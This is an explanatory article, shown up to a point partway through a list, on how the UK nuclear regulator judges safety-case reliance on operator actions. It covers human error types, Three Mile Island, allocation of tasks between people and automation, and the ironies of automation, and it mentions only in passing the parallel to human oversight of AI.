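# Crediting operator actions in nuclear safety cases, and what the limits imply for human oversight of AI

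## What it means to credit an operator action

The company that runs a nuclear power station has to show a regulator that people and machinery together keep it safe. Its argument may rely on an operator doing a particular thing after a fault, such as starting a pump or opening a valve. Engineers call this taking credit for the action, or crediting it. A credited action is part of the station's protection, just as a containment wall is, so if the operator does not perform it, the station has less protection than the company claimed. The UK's nuclear regulator publishes detailed guidance on when a company may take such credit. Developers of AI systems make a similar claim when they argue that a person will notice a failure and stop it.

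### Safety cases and the law

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and attaches conditions to each licence. Licence Condition 23 requires the licensee (the company holding the licence) to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a facility or activity is safe enough to operate.

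Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), or SAPs. They look for a trail from each claim, through an argument, to evidence. They also expect the case to be usable by operators and maintenance staff, who need to know the limits within which they must keep the plant, and by the directors, who answer for the site. Writing a safety case does not by itself make a plant safe, and ONR warns licensees against using one to justify decisions they have already made.

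The SAPs are guidance to inspectors. Eight fundamental principles use the word "must" because they reflect UK law and international practice. The rest use "should", and a licensee may argue its case differently if it can show an equivalent outcome. ONR's technical assessment guides sit beneath the SAPs, and each explains to inspectors how to apply the principles in one area, such as human reliability. Licensees are legally bound by the licence conditions and by the general duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which ONR usually expresses as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A licensee normally starts from established good practice. Where good practice is unclear or the case is complex, it has to keep adding protection until it can show that the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

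ONR consulted on a revision of the SAPs between July and September 2026 and expected to publish the final text in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for*, 2026). The revision is part of a wider overhaul of nuclear regulation. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted a review's finding that regulation had become overly cautious and too slow. The taskforce behind the review wanted government to define tolerable risk, and safety cases to be working documents for licensees again, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Site operators have promised simpler safety cases, with new methods in place by mid-2027 (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity*, 2026). The government's work on defining risk was more than 90 days late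 by the end of September (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). A new definition of tolerable risk could affect how far a licensee has to go in replacing people with equipment.

### A reactor without feedwater

For example, a pressurised water reactor can lose all its feedwater, the water that its steam generators boil to drive the turbine. Pumps push a separate supply of high-pressure water through the core to carry heat to the steam generators. If the main and standby feedwater pumps both stop supplying water, the reactor shuts down, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat. Once the steam generators boil dry, they can no longer remove this heat. Pressure in the reactor circuit rises, steam escapes through relief valves, and the water level eventually drops below the top of the core.

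The crew can prevent this with "feed and bleed" cooling. They inject water straight into the reactor circuit and hold valves open so that steam carries the heat out. They have to start before the falling water exposes the fuel. They may be reluctant, because they must deliberately open a circuit designed to keep radioactive water in, and they have a reason to wait if they think feedwater might come back in a few minutes.

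### Possible, expected and credited

Feed and bleed is possible on a reactor with suitable pumps and valves, but an inspector learns very little from that alone. If the licensee also writes the action into its emergency procedures and trains crews in it, everyone expects the crew to do it. The safety case might still not rely on the action, because the licensee may have shown that other equipment keeps the core covered whatever the crew does.

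A licensee credits an operator action when its fault analysis assumes that the crew will carry out the action correctly and in time, and its conclusion about safety depends on that assumption. One way to check for this dependence is to remove the action from the analysis. If the plant still meets every required criterion, including any requirement for a backup, the safety case does not depend on the action.

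Under guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a crew may have wide freedom to act in the first minutes of a fault even though the safety case assumes that they do nothing useful. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) advises inspectors that operators should be able to start a safety system before the automatic signal does, and to restore one that has failed. A licensee may even want early action for commercial reasons. The design should still stop operators from disabling a safety system that is responding correctly to a fault.

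The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) treats equipment similarly. If the licensee has not claimed an item as a safety measure, analysts typically assume either that it stays in its pre-fault state or that it works as specified, whichever leads to the worse outcome. The term "safety measure" covers operator actions, alone or in combination with procedures and safety systems.

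A safety case can also credit an operator action without saying so. For example, an analyst may assume that workers leave a room promptly after a leak. This lowers the estimated dose, perhaps enough that the fault no longer needs a full analysis, but the result then depends on the workers leaving. The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants such estimates to allow for a blocked exit, an injury, initial confusion, or someone staying behind to fix the problem. Where such an assumption is important to the safety case, the licensee may need to treat the behaviour as an administrative control, which is a safety measure that people carry out, according to the regulator's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022). This seems right, since reliance on people is harder to check when it is unstated.

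### Three analyses, three treatments of people

What credit amounts to depends on the kind of fault analysis. A power reactor needs all three of the kinds that ONR recognises.

Design basis analysis is conservative and follows set rules. It covers faults that could cause significant harm and are estimated to occur more than about once in 100,000 years. For each fault, the licensee shows that the plant would cope even if the fault began in the worst permitted condition and one further random failure occurred among the safety measures. The analyst does not calculate the overall risk. The analyst assumes that a credited operator action succeeds after a cautious delay, commonly thirty minutes for actions in the control room.

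For faults that occur more often than once in a thousand years, such as failures of the main feedwater pumps, ONR also expects a second, diverse safety measure. So far as is reasonably practicable, it should not share power supplies, control systems or human resources with the first. If a designer names the standby feedwater pumps as the first measure and feed and bleed as the second, the designer has credited the crew with starting feed and bleed, even though they have to do so only if the standby pumps fail too. If the same crew must also start the standby pumps by hand, the two measures are less independent because both rely on that crew.

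Probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) estimates how often combinations of equipment and human failures will cause accidents. The analyst assigns a probability to the crew failing, so credit is a matter of degree. The lower the probability, the more the safety case relies on the crew. The analysis also includes earlier mistakes, such as a maintenance error that left a valve in the wrong position. Timings are best estimates, with no standard delay, so a licensee might give feed and bleed some credit in its PSA even when the crew would have to act too early for design basis credit.

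Severe accident analysis starts from a plant that is already badly damaged and examines what could still limit the harm. Much of this may depend on human action, sometimes with portable equipment stored off site. The analysis normally uses realistic estimates. But operators know such accidents only from emergency exercises and perhaps some sessions on simulators with limited models, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors to treat claims for early action with considerable caution. That caution is justified because evidence about human performance is thinnest in these accidents, where people may matter most.

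### When ONR accepts a claim

Before asking whether a crew could do the job, an inspector asks why a crew should have to. Paragraph 155 of the SAPs ranks safety measures, and a designer should choose from as near the top as possible:

1. passive measures, which need no control system, active safety system or human intervention
2. active equipment that starts automatically
3. active equipment that someone has to start by hand after the fault
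4. administrative measures
5. mitigation, such as filtering a release

Feed and bleed started by the crew belongs on the third line of the list. A licensee that chooses a measure from the top of the list can still add one from lower down as further defence. But if a licensee relies on people, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a robust demonstration that the options higher up are not reasonably practicable. This is the ALARP duty applied to the choice between a person and a machine.

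Paragraph 633 then sets conditions for claiming operator actions in design basis analysis. The first is sufficient time. Engineers model the fault to find how long the crew has, and analysis or observation of the task shows how long the crew needs. The second is adequate information for diagnosis. In the feedwater example, instruments must let the crew recognise that the plant has lost every source of feedwater, which requires a different response from losing one pump.

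The remaining conditions are appropriate written procedures, assurance that people comply with them, and suitable training. ONR requires the procedures "for existing facilities", presumably because a reactor still being designed has no finished procedures. At that stage a licensee can offer assumptions, which it must later replace with evidence. The compliance condition matters for feed and bleed, because a clear instruction to open the valves is ineffective if crews tend to wait in the hope of recovering a pump.

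The wording is "only if", so meeting these conditions is not enough for credit, and the licensee must also analyse the action. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) treats an action as substantiated once evidence shows that it is feasible and sufficiently reliable. The guide calls the statements that need this evidence "human-based safety claims". A feasible action may still be unreliable, because a crew with ample time can misread the situation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reminds inspectors that available time is never the only influence on performance.

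Much of the supporting evidence falls under the twelve human factors principles in the SAPs, which carry the code EHF.

| Code | Subject | What the licensee should do |
|---|---|---|
| EHF.1 | Integration | Build human factors into design, assessment and management throughout the facility's life |
| EHF.2 | Allocation of safety actions | Minimise dependence on people and justify the split between people and equipment |
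| EHF.3 | Actions affecting safety | Identify them systematically for every operating mode, fault and accident in the case |
| EHF.4 | Administrative controls | Identify those that keep the plant within its operating rules or bring it back |
| EHF.5 | Task analysis | Analyse important tasks in proportion, to justify that they deliver their safety functions |
| EHF.6 | Workspaces | Design them for reliable work by their intended users |
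| EHF.7 | User interfaces | Provide suitable displays and controls wherever people need them |
| EHF.8 | Competence | Work out systematically what skills people need and deliver them |
| EHF.9 | Procedures | Write procedures that support reliable performance |
| EHF.10 | Human reliability | Identify and analyse all human actions and administrative controls necessary for safety |
| EHF.11 | Staffing | Have enough competent people in all operational states |
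| EHF.12 | Fitness for duty | Manage fatigue, stress and other threats to people's fitness for safety actions |

A licensee that credits an operator action takes on obligations that last as long as it relies on the action. The licensee should classify the action by its importance to safety, much as it would classify a pump. Licence Condition 24 requires written instructions for operations that may affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for a clear link from the fault analysis to the instruction the operator follows. If the licensee later changes the control room or the procedures, the evidence may no longer support the claim.

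When a licensee cannot produce the evidence, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects it to change the plant's design or operation so that the action is no longer needed, or to reduce the claim to one it can substantiate. For the reactor without feedwater, the licensee might make the injection start automatically, or add another source of feedwater so that the crew has longer to act.

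## Errors before, at the start of, and after a fault

A licensee that automates the injection in feed and bleed still relies on people. Technicians set the sensors that start the injection, and a wrong setting could delay it. If the licensee adds another source of feedwater instead, someone has to reopen its valves after each test. The Office for Nuclear Regulation therefore expects a safety case to cover three types of human action.

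Type A actions happen before any fault, during inspection, maintenance, testing and calibration. An error leaves equipment unable to function and stays hidden, or "latent", until a fault occurs and the equipment is needed. Type B actions belong to normal operation or maintenance, and an error in one of them starts a fault. Type C actions, such as feed and bleed, respond to a fault, and an error can make the response fail.

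Analysts enter each error in the probabilistic model as a human failure event. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, describe this event as the link between human reliability analysis and the plant's risk model. The model uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a fault and branches forward according to whether each safety function works. A fault tree starts from one failure, such as the loss of auxiliary (standby) feedwater, and works back to the equipment failures and human errors that could cause it.

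### Type A: errors that wait

To find Type A errors, an analyst goes through the plant's routine tests, calibrations and repairs and asks what state the equipment would be in if someone did the job wrongly. Records of past events can reveal tasks the analyst missed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the analyst to identify every activity that could cause a given hidden failure, and to justify leaving any out. For a reactor that has no maintenance procedures yet, the licensee also needs a way to carry the analyst's assumptions about the work into the procedures later.

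The analyst normally puts the error in the fault tree of the system it disables. "Valve left closed after test" appears alongside "pump fails to start", and either one stops the flow through that line. Equipment reliability figures may already include some maintenance errors, so the analyst adds a separate probability only for errors those figures leave out.

How long an error stays hidden matters as much as how often people make it. Suppose technicians test a valve monthly and leave it closed after one test in a thousand. If nobody notices until the next test, the valve is wrongly closed about a thousandth of the time. A daily check that always caught the error would cut this to about a thirty-thousandth.

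In NEA's *Collection and Analysis of Common-Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025), analysts for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency list the usual ways of catching such errors:

- a test after the maintenance or calibration
- an independent check against a written checklist
- a later check by the person who did the work, also with a checklist
- a check of equipment status every shift or every day
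- an alarm or other signal that is hard to miss

A licensee that relies on one of these has to show that it would reveal the error in question. Running a pump through a test loop, for example, does not show whether the valve to the steam generator is open.

### Type B: errors that start a fault

The search for Type B errors covers much of the same work. An analyst examines the procedures for reconfiguring, testing and maintaining the plant, and asks whether a slip could disturb it while it is running. Shutdown needs a separate search because staff do much more by hand then.

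These errors enter the model at the head of the event tree, as part of the frequency of the initiating fault. Analysts often do not model them individually, because plant records of how often reactors lose main feedwater, for example, already include the losses that people caused. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts this for a reactor at full power if the licensee justifies that the data capture the human actions adequately. The analyst still needs to model a mistake explicitly if it both stops the main feedwater and disables the standby supply, because an overall frequency can hide the fact that the fault and the loss of protection happen together.

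A person may be able to undo a Type B error if the plant responds slowly. Otherwise, recovery depends on automatic protection and the crew's response, so prevention matters more here. Interlocks, for example, can block a dangerous valve movement.

### Type C: errors in the response

An analyst finds required Type C actions by following each accident sequence and asking what the crew has to do, and which alarm, instrument or procedure step would prompt them. The analyst can model a failure to act as a branch of the event tree or, if the crew starts a system by hand, as an entry in that system's fault tree. Some analysts split the failure into two events: not recognising what to do, and doing it badly.

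A crew can recover from its own error if something prompts it to look again, such as a new alarm, a change in the plant's behaviour or the arrival of the next shift. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns inspectors about claims of recovery that rely on a long time window, with no explanation of what would happen during that time to correct the mistake.

### Omission and commission

The three types differ in when the error takes effect. Analysts also separate errors of omission, in which someone fails to perform a required action such as starting feed and bleed, from errors of commission, in which someone does something inappropriate that makes matters worse, such as stopping injection pumps that the reactor needs. Either can happen at any stage. For example, a technician who forgets to reopen a valve commits a Type A error of omission.

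Probabilistic analysis usually focuses on errors of omission. Podofillini, Dang and colleagues (2013) say in *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor* that analysts struggle both to decide which errors of commission to model and to estimate their probabilities.

Omissions are easier to list than unrequired actions because the required actions are already written down. If the procedures for a fault call for twenty actions, the analyst has roughly twenty omissions to consider. An unrequired action could involve any of hundreds of controls at any moment, and its harm depends on the state of the plant. Most of these combinations are harmless or implausible. The dangerous ones tend to involve actions that would be right for a different fault, so the analyst has to work out what the crew might wrongly believe as well as which controls they might operate.

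The usual way of building the model makes this harder. Boring and Joe (2014) point out in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* that nuclear analysts normally start from hardware failures and work out which of them a person could cause. Human factors specialists would more often start with the task, look for opportunities for error, and then ask which ones affect risk. An analyst starting from a list of failed pumps may well include "operator stops pump", but the list doesn't show why a competent operator would do it.

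Several methods try to narrow the search, and the first part of Reer's two-part *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (2008) covers only this problem. In a comparison of such methods, analysts at the engineering firm Lloyd's Register noted that ATHEANA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concentrates on the error-forcing context. Its developers use this term for a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes a wrong action likely. In CESA, which Podofillini and his co-authors tried on a boiling water reactor, analysts start with actions that operators take in some events and look for other events in which the same actions would do harm.

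The Office for Nuclear Regulation wants the licensee to analyse opportunities for misdiagnosis systematically and to identify the resulting errors completely. A crew's mistaken action normally belongs in the event tree if it changes the course of the accident, and in a system's fault tree if it switches off that system when it should be running. A licensee can show that its search was systematic, but completeness is much harder to defend when its methods work by narrowing the search. A design that physically prevents a harmful action is better evidence than a long list of misdiagnoses.

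### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 probably included all three types of error. The reactor was running at 97 per cent power. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by President Carter's commission of inquiry, the first feedwater pump stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. The turbine shut down within two seconds, and then the reactor shut down.

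Workers had been trying to clear a blockage in equipment that purifies the feedwater. The leading explanation is that water got into the compressed-air lines that control the equipment's valves, causing them to close and cut off the flow to the pumps. Investigators did not establish this with certainty, but if it is correct, the Type B error occurred during the maintenance work.

The emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, and an operator saw them running 14 seconds into the accident. Their water could not reach the steam generators because a valve on each of the two lines was closed. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with those valves closed. The control panel had a light for each valve, but a maintenance tag covered one light and the operator missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the crew discovered the closed valves and opened them.

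Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier, and the simplest explanation is that nobody reopened them. That would be a Type A error. A systematic check of valve positions at shift changes might have caught it, but the plant had none. But the President's Commission could not rule out that someone had closed the valves later from outside the control room, or that the operators had closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident, which would be a Type C error of commission.

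Meanwhile a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor circuit, had opened as it should and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. High-pressure injection started automatically after about two minutes. The circuit was losing water, but the open valve was drawing what remained up into the pressuriser. The operators saw the water level there rising and concluded that the circuit was becoming too full, which they had been trained to avoid. Less than five minutes into the accident they stopped one injection pump and throttled the flow from the other. The leak continued for more than two hours before anyone closed the backup valve that stopped it, and about half the core melted.

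Throttling the injection was a Type C error of commission, and leaving the backup valve open was an error of omission. Both came from the same misdiagnosis. In a probabilistic model, the loss of feedwater would start the event tree. The closed valves would go into the fault tree for emergency feedwater, and the throttling would go into the fault tree for injection.

Early and later accounts weighted the errors differently. Eight days after the accident, NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) placed the closed feedwater valves first in a preliminary list of six failures behind the core damage. The President's Commission later judged that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the injection running. It also blamed their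 training, procedures and control room design for their actions.

An analyst searching for errors of commission in 1978 could have foreseen this one from the operating record, because another crew had already made it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection. Nothing serious followed, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission found that the manufacturer and the NRC had both investigated the event and had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions.

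### Cases that strain the classes

Suppose four sensors measure reactor pressure, and injection starts when any two of them detect a low value, so it fails only if at least three are wrong. If each sensor had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of miscalibration, the chance of failure would be about four in a billion. But one technician may calibrate all four in a morning with the same reference gauge. If the gauge is wrong on one occasion in a thousand, the chance of failure is about one in a thousand, which is about 250,000 times higher.

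This is still a Type A error, but the analyst has to model it as a single event that disables all four channels. Comparing the sensors with one another would not reveal the error, because they agree, and a retest with the same gauge would repeat it. It would help to use a second gauge, or to have different people calibrate the channels on different days. If the gauge were wrong in the other direction, the sensors might start the injection when nothing was wrong, and the same mistake would be a Type B error.

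Operating records suggest that such errors cause many common-cause failures, in which one cause affects several similar components. The NEA analysts searched an international database of 1,709 of these events and found 397 that potentially involved hidden human errors. These made up 23 per cent of all the events, but 47 per cent (64 of 137) of the most severe, in which every component in the group failed. For motor-operated valves, they made up eight of the nine most severe events. The database contains only failures with a shared cause, so it does not give the human share of all equipment failures. It does suggest that shared failures caused by people are more likely than others to disable the whole group.

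The analysts studied 51 of the complete failures in detail and traced 76 per cent of them mainly to deficient procedures. A faulty procedure can mislead every technician who follows it, so assigning a different technician is a weak defence if the instructions stay the same. The NEA warns that human reliability analyses often leave out such dependencies.

A maintenance error made during recovery belongs with Type C because the fault has already begun, even though the work resembles Type A. For example, a technician might repair a standby pump an hour into an accident and leave its outlet valve closed, and the error would stay hidden until the crew tried the pump. The SAPs require the PSA to include errors in repair and recovery. An analyst who credits the repair has to include this error as one way the repair could fail, and should be cautious about using a probability from routine maintenance,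 where the technician is under less pressure and has time for a full test.

Some errors fit none of the definitions well. An engineer who calculates the wrong setting for a safety system creates a hidden failure without touching the plant. The managers who did not follow up the Davis-Besse warning did not misalign any equipment, but they left other crews less prepared. Under the SAPs, licensees should consider how engineers, analysts, managers and directors affect safety, so they cannot limit their search for errors to the three types.

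### Beyond the control room

If a licensee analyses only the control room response, it takes as given how often faults begin and what equipment works when they do. Both depend partly on people. The licensee may also test the response under conditions that are too favourable, with every valve in the right position and every instrument reading correctly. The crew at Three Mile Island had to diagnose a stuck valve while also dealing with closed valves that should have been open.

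*Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2001), from the US national laboratory INEEL, covers 37 significant events at nuclear plants in which human performance played a part. Every event involved more than one error, and latent errors appeared four times as often as errors in the response. The review counts design mistakes and failures to correct known problems as latent, so its category is wider than Type A. A count of errors is also a poor measure of risk, since one wrong decision in the control room can outweigh several mistakes elsewhere. Even so, an analysis of the response alone would miss most of the errors in the review.

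Licensees sometimes argue that they need little human reliability analysis because the calculated risk stays low even if people always fail. The Office for Nuclear Regulation replies that this works only if the licensee has identified all the errors and the possible dependencies between them. For example, setting the crew's probability of failure to one does not account for a miscalibrated sensor that the model leaves out. The regulator adds that the licensee must still look for reasonably practicable improvements.

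## Dividing functions between people and automation

A licensee can usually consider automating a task as one improvement. Engineers call the choice between a person and a machine allocation of function. Under principle EHF.2 in the SAPs, designers should depend as little as possible on human action to keep the plant in a stable, safe state or return it to one. They should also substantiate how they have divided safety actions between people and equipment. A licensee that automates a task therefore has to justify that choice too, including any new work it creates for operators.

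In some cases, the speed required determines whether a function should be automated. Under the SAPs, protection should be automatic where a response has to be rapid and reliable, and for faults that develop in less than about thirty minutes. Relying on operators to follow a procedure may be acceptable when the demand is lighter or the timescale longer. Feed and bleed can fit either category, depending partly on how much water the steam generators hold when the feedwater stops.

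### Fitts's list and its limits

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review of 123 sources carried out at the NRC, reproduces the list. Fitts thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. He thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, computing, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign a task to people or machines according to the abilities it needed.

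ONR's *Allocation of Function Between Human and Engineered Systems* (2023) tells inspectors to challenge licensees who rely on such a list alone. Machines can now do much of what Fitts reserved for people, such as diagnosing abnormal conditions, and the list doesn't help when either a person or a machine could do the job. People and machines also share many functions. For example, a rule may limit where an operator can move a crane, and a protection system stops the crane if the operator breaks the rule.

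The list also treats each task in isolation. ONR warns that testing and repairing a machine, and recovering from its faults, can be harder than the task it took over and can make the whole system less reliable.

### How ONR expects licensees to decide

ONR describes four steps: identify the functions, set the criteria for allocating them, allocate them, and then verify and validate the result.

To identify functions, a team of engineers, safety analysts, human factors specialists and operators breaks the plant's goals into smaller and smaller parts. The team can stop when it reaches the control of a single parameter or piece of equipment. Licensees often inherit most of their functions from an earlier design, but ONR does not let them assume that the old allocation is still right.

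The licensee should set its criteria before it allocates any functions, so that it cannot choose criteria to suit a decision it has already made. The criteria should cover legal requirements, the maturity of the technology, workload, and the effect of automation on operators' awareness and trust. They should also help identify conflicts between functions. For example, an automatic lock that protects a vital area from intruders might delay an operator who urgently needs to enter to carry out a safety action.

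ONR also lists biases that can distort the choice. A licensee may favour the cheapest option, or give a task to people because a safety case for software is difficult to write. It may also assume that an operator can perform any function the technology can't perform reliably. This mistake is especially easy to make because, in theory, an operator is always available.

For the allocation itself, ONR points to four classes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA):

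- functions that designers must automate, because of law, codes or standards
- functions that are better automated
- functions that designers should give to people
- functions that people and machines should share

The licensee uses its criteria to sort every function outside the "must automate" class and records its reasons in case it has to revisit a decision.

Verification checks that each task has the instruments, controls, procedures and training it needs, and that the design meets the relevant standards. Validation tests whether people and equipment perform well enough. For a new reactor control room, validation includes trials of the whole system. ONR also advises monitoring the allocation in service, because some problems appear only then.

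### Levels of automation

Allocation is rarely a choice between a person and a machine for the whole job. ONR divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Automation can take over any of them. The regulator also gives seven example levels of automation:

1. Full local manual control, at the equipment itself.
2. Remote manual control, for example from a control room.
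3. Remote control through technology that amplifies or limits what the operator does.
4. Manually initiated sequences, in which the operator sees the need and starts an automatic series of steps.
5. Advisory automation, in which the system sees the need and the operator permits or carries out the action.
6. Transparent automatic control, in which the system acts and informs the operator when it starts and finishes.
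7. Opaque automatic control, in which the system acts without the operator being aware of it.

The last level conflicts with another of ONR's principles, that automation should not operate or fail silently.

Feed and bleed could work at several of these levels. The table compares three.

| Level | What the system does | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote manual control | Displays readings and sounds alarms | Recognise that all feedwater is lost, decide to act, start the pumps, open the valves and check the flow |
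| Advisory automation | Detects the loss, recommends feed and bleed, and runs it with permission | Judge the recommendation, give permission in time, and act unaided if no recommendation comes |
| Transparent automatic control | Detects the loss, starts feed and bleed and reports progress | Confirm that it has worked, finish it by hand if it stops partway, and stop it if it started wrongly |

With remote manual control, the safety case credits the crew with every step from diagnosis to action. Advisory automation makes the diagnosis easier, but the safety case still credits the crew with giving permission, and they may still wait in the hope of recovering a pump. They may also come to depend on the recommendation, and so take longer to see the problem if a failed sensor prevents the recommendation from appearing.

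If feed and bleed starts automatically, the safety case no longer credits operators with starting it, but it must address unwanted starts. A wrongly set sensor could open the relief valves on a healthy reactor and release coolant unnecessarily. The designer can require more sensors to agree before the system acts, but then a few failed sensors are more likely to block a start that the reactor needs. If the pumps start but a valve stays shut, the crew must work out where the sequence stopped and complete it. They may have less time and understand the situation less well than if they had controlled the sequence from the beginning.

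### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial process plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that leftover tasks like these are a general problem. She observed that designers who see operators as unreliable try to remove them, but designers make errors too. They also leave operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Operators typically have to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

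Taking over from automation requires skill, and skills deteriorate without use. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may overcorrect when taking over, and then be unable to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or the correction. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later operators would not have.

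An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. On manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once must decide with very little information. Because a takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, that operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

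Watching the system is hard for different reasons. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and may not know enough to do that.

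Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. The operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. ONR's requirement that automation fail "gracefully" is consistent with this, since it means a clear indication of failure and enough time to respond. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge thought reliable automatic protection was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable,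 she thought they should not build the plant.

Her argument applies only partly to feed and bleed. Crews never do it in normal operation, so automating it takes away no everyday practice, and they would have to learn it on a simulator either way. The loss of awareness is a bigger concern. Her point about practice applies better to routine work, such as controlling feedwater during startup.

In *Three laws good*, Cook, Simpson and colleagues at the defence company BAE Systems describe a similar problem in safety cases. They point out that the cost of proving software rises steeply with the number of equipment failures it has to handle. Designers therefore tend to automate the cases where most equipment works and leave the rest to the operator, which they call "residualisation". The operator gets the hardest cases, for which human reliability analysis supports only weak claims. The plant is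 rarely in these conditions, but that is little reassurance if they are the ones in which accidents happen.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training, procedures and design. These methods often aim to remove variation in human performance, although few of them would work if people did not adapt. If that is right, reducing dependence on people may also remove some ability to cope with faults that nobody analysed. A safety case would not show this loss because it never credited that ability.

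### What the experiments found

Experiments broadly support Bainbridge on what happens when automation fails, though they also show clear benefits when it works. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reviewed the research for the NRC. In the broadest result, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies and found that when automation performed more of a task, especially the later stages of choosing and carrying out actions, people and machines together did better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. A designer might accept that trade-off if failures are very rare, but it is much harder to accept if the safety case relies on the crew to recover from them.

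Manzey and colleagues asked students to manage a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The help they received ranged from none to a system that diagnosed faults and corrected them once the student approved. Every kind of automation improved performance, and more automation improved it further. But students followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have. There was also some evidence that they lost manual skill at the highest level of automation. The same could happen with advisory feed and bleed, where the crew's approval is supposed to be a check.

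Jou, Yenn and Yang had graduate students act as operators in a simulated reactor shutdown. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload, but the students were less aware of the plant's state.

These participants were mostly students working on simplified systems, and professional crews may do better. But professionals can fail in the same way. In 2009, faulty airspeed readings caused the autopilot of Air France flight 447 to disconnect over the Atlantic. Accident investigators found that the pilots probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed information, and all 228 people on board died.

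Adaptive automation, one proposed remedy, moves tasks between people and machines during operation, for instance when workload rises or performance drops. If people lose awareness because they have nothing to do, giving them the task back from time to time should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with non-professionals in a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while also overseeing automated engine monitoring, which some of them periodically had to do by hand. Their monitoring improved by about 66 per cent after these manual periods. One group took over on a fixed timetable, so the practice itself may have mattered more than any adaptation to the person. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures.

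Other results are less encouraging. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi found that switching between manual and automatic modes disrupted Tetris players' thinking in both directions. In a study by Shaw and colleagues, students controlling drones did better when they had more levels of automation to choose from, but were no better at handling an unexpected event. Several experiments also compared adaptive automation only with manual control, so any benefit may have come from the automation alone.

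Dickerson and colleagues found more agreement. They reviewed 123 sources and report that all 111 that discussed how to keep people involved favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it in advance. Most recommended a moderate level of automation, in which the system acts after approval or acts unless the operator intervenes in time. Few experiments have tested recovery from failure, so the evidence seems weaker than this agreement suggests.

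Some designers have adopted the simpler remedy of regular practice. NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, planned a highly automated plant whose operators would perform some of the automated tasks by hand from time to time.

### Reactors that credit no operator action

Designers can avoid many of these problems if the plant does not need an operator to respond to a fault. Some new reactors come close to this by relying on physical properties. In natural circulation, warm water rises and cooler water takes its place, which can cool the core without pumps. Dickerson and colleagues argue that designers should consider such features alongside people and automation when they allocate functions. If a steam generator tube ruptures, for example, an automatic system shuts down the reactor, operators isolate the damaged steam generator, and natural circulation cools the core without anyone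 controlling it.

US rules now include a category for plants that need no credited operator action. It forms part of 10 CFR Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, a law firm's briefing. Section 53.800, which the US government publishes online as eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, lists five criteria:

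- The plant meets its safety performance criteria without relying on human action to mitigate an event.
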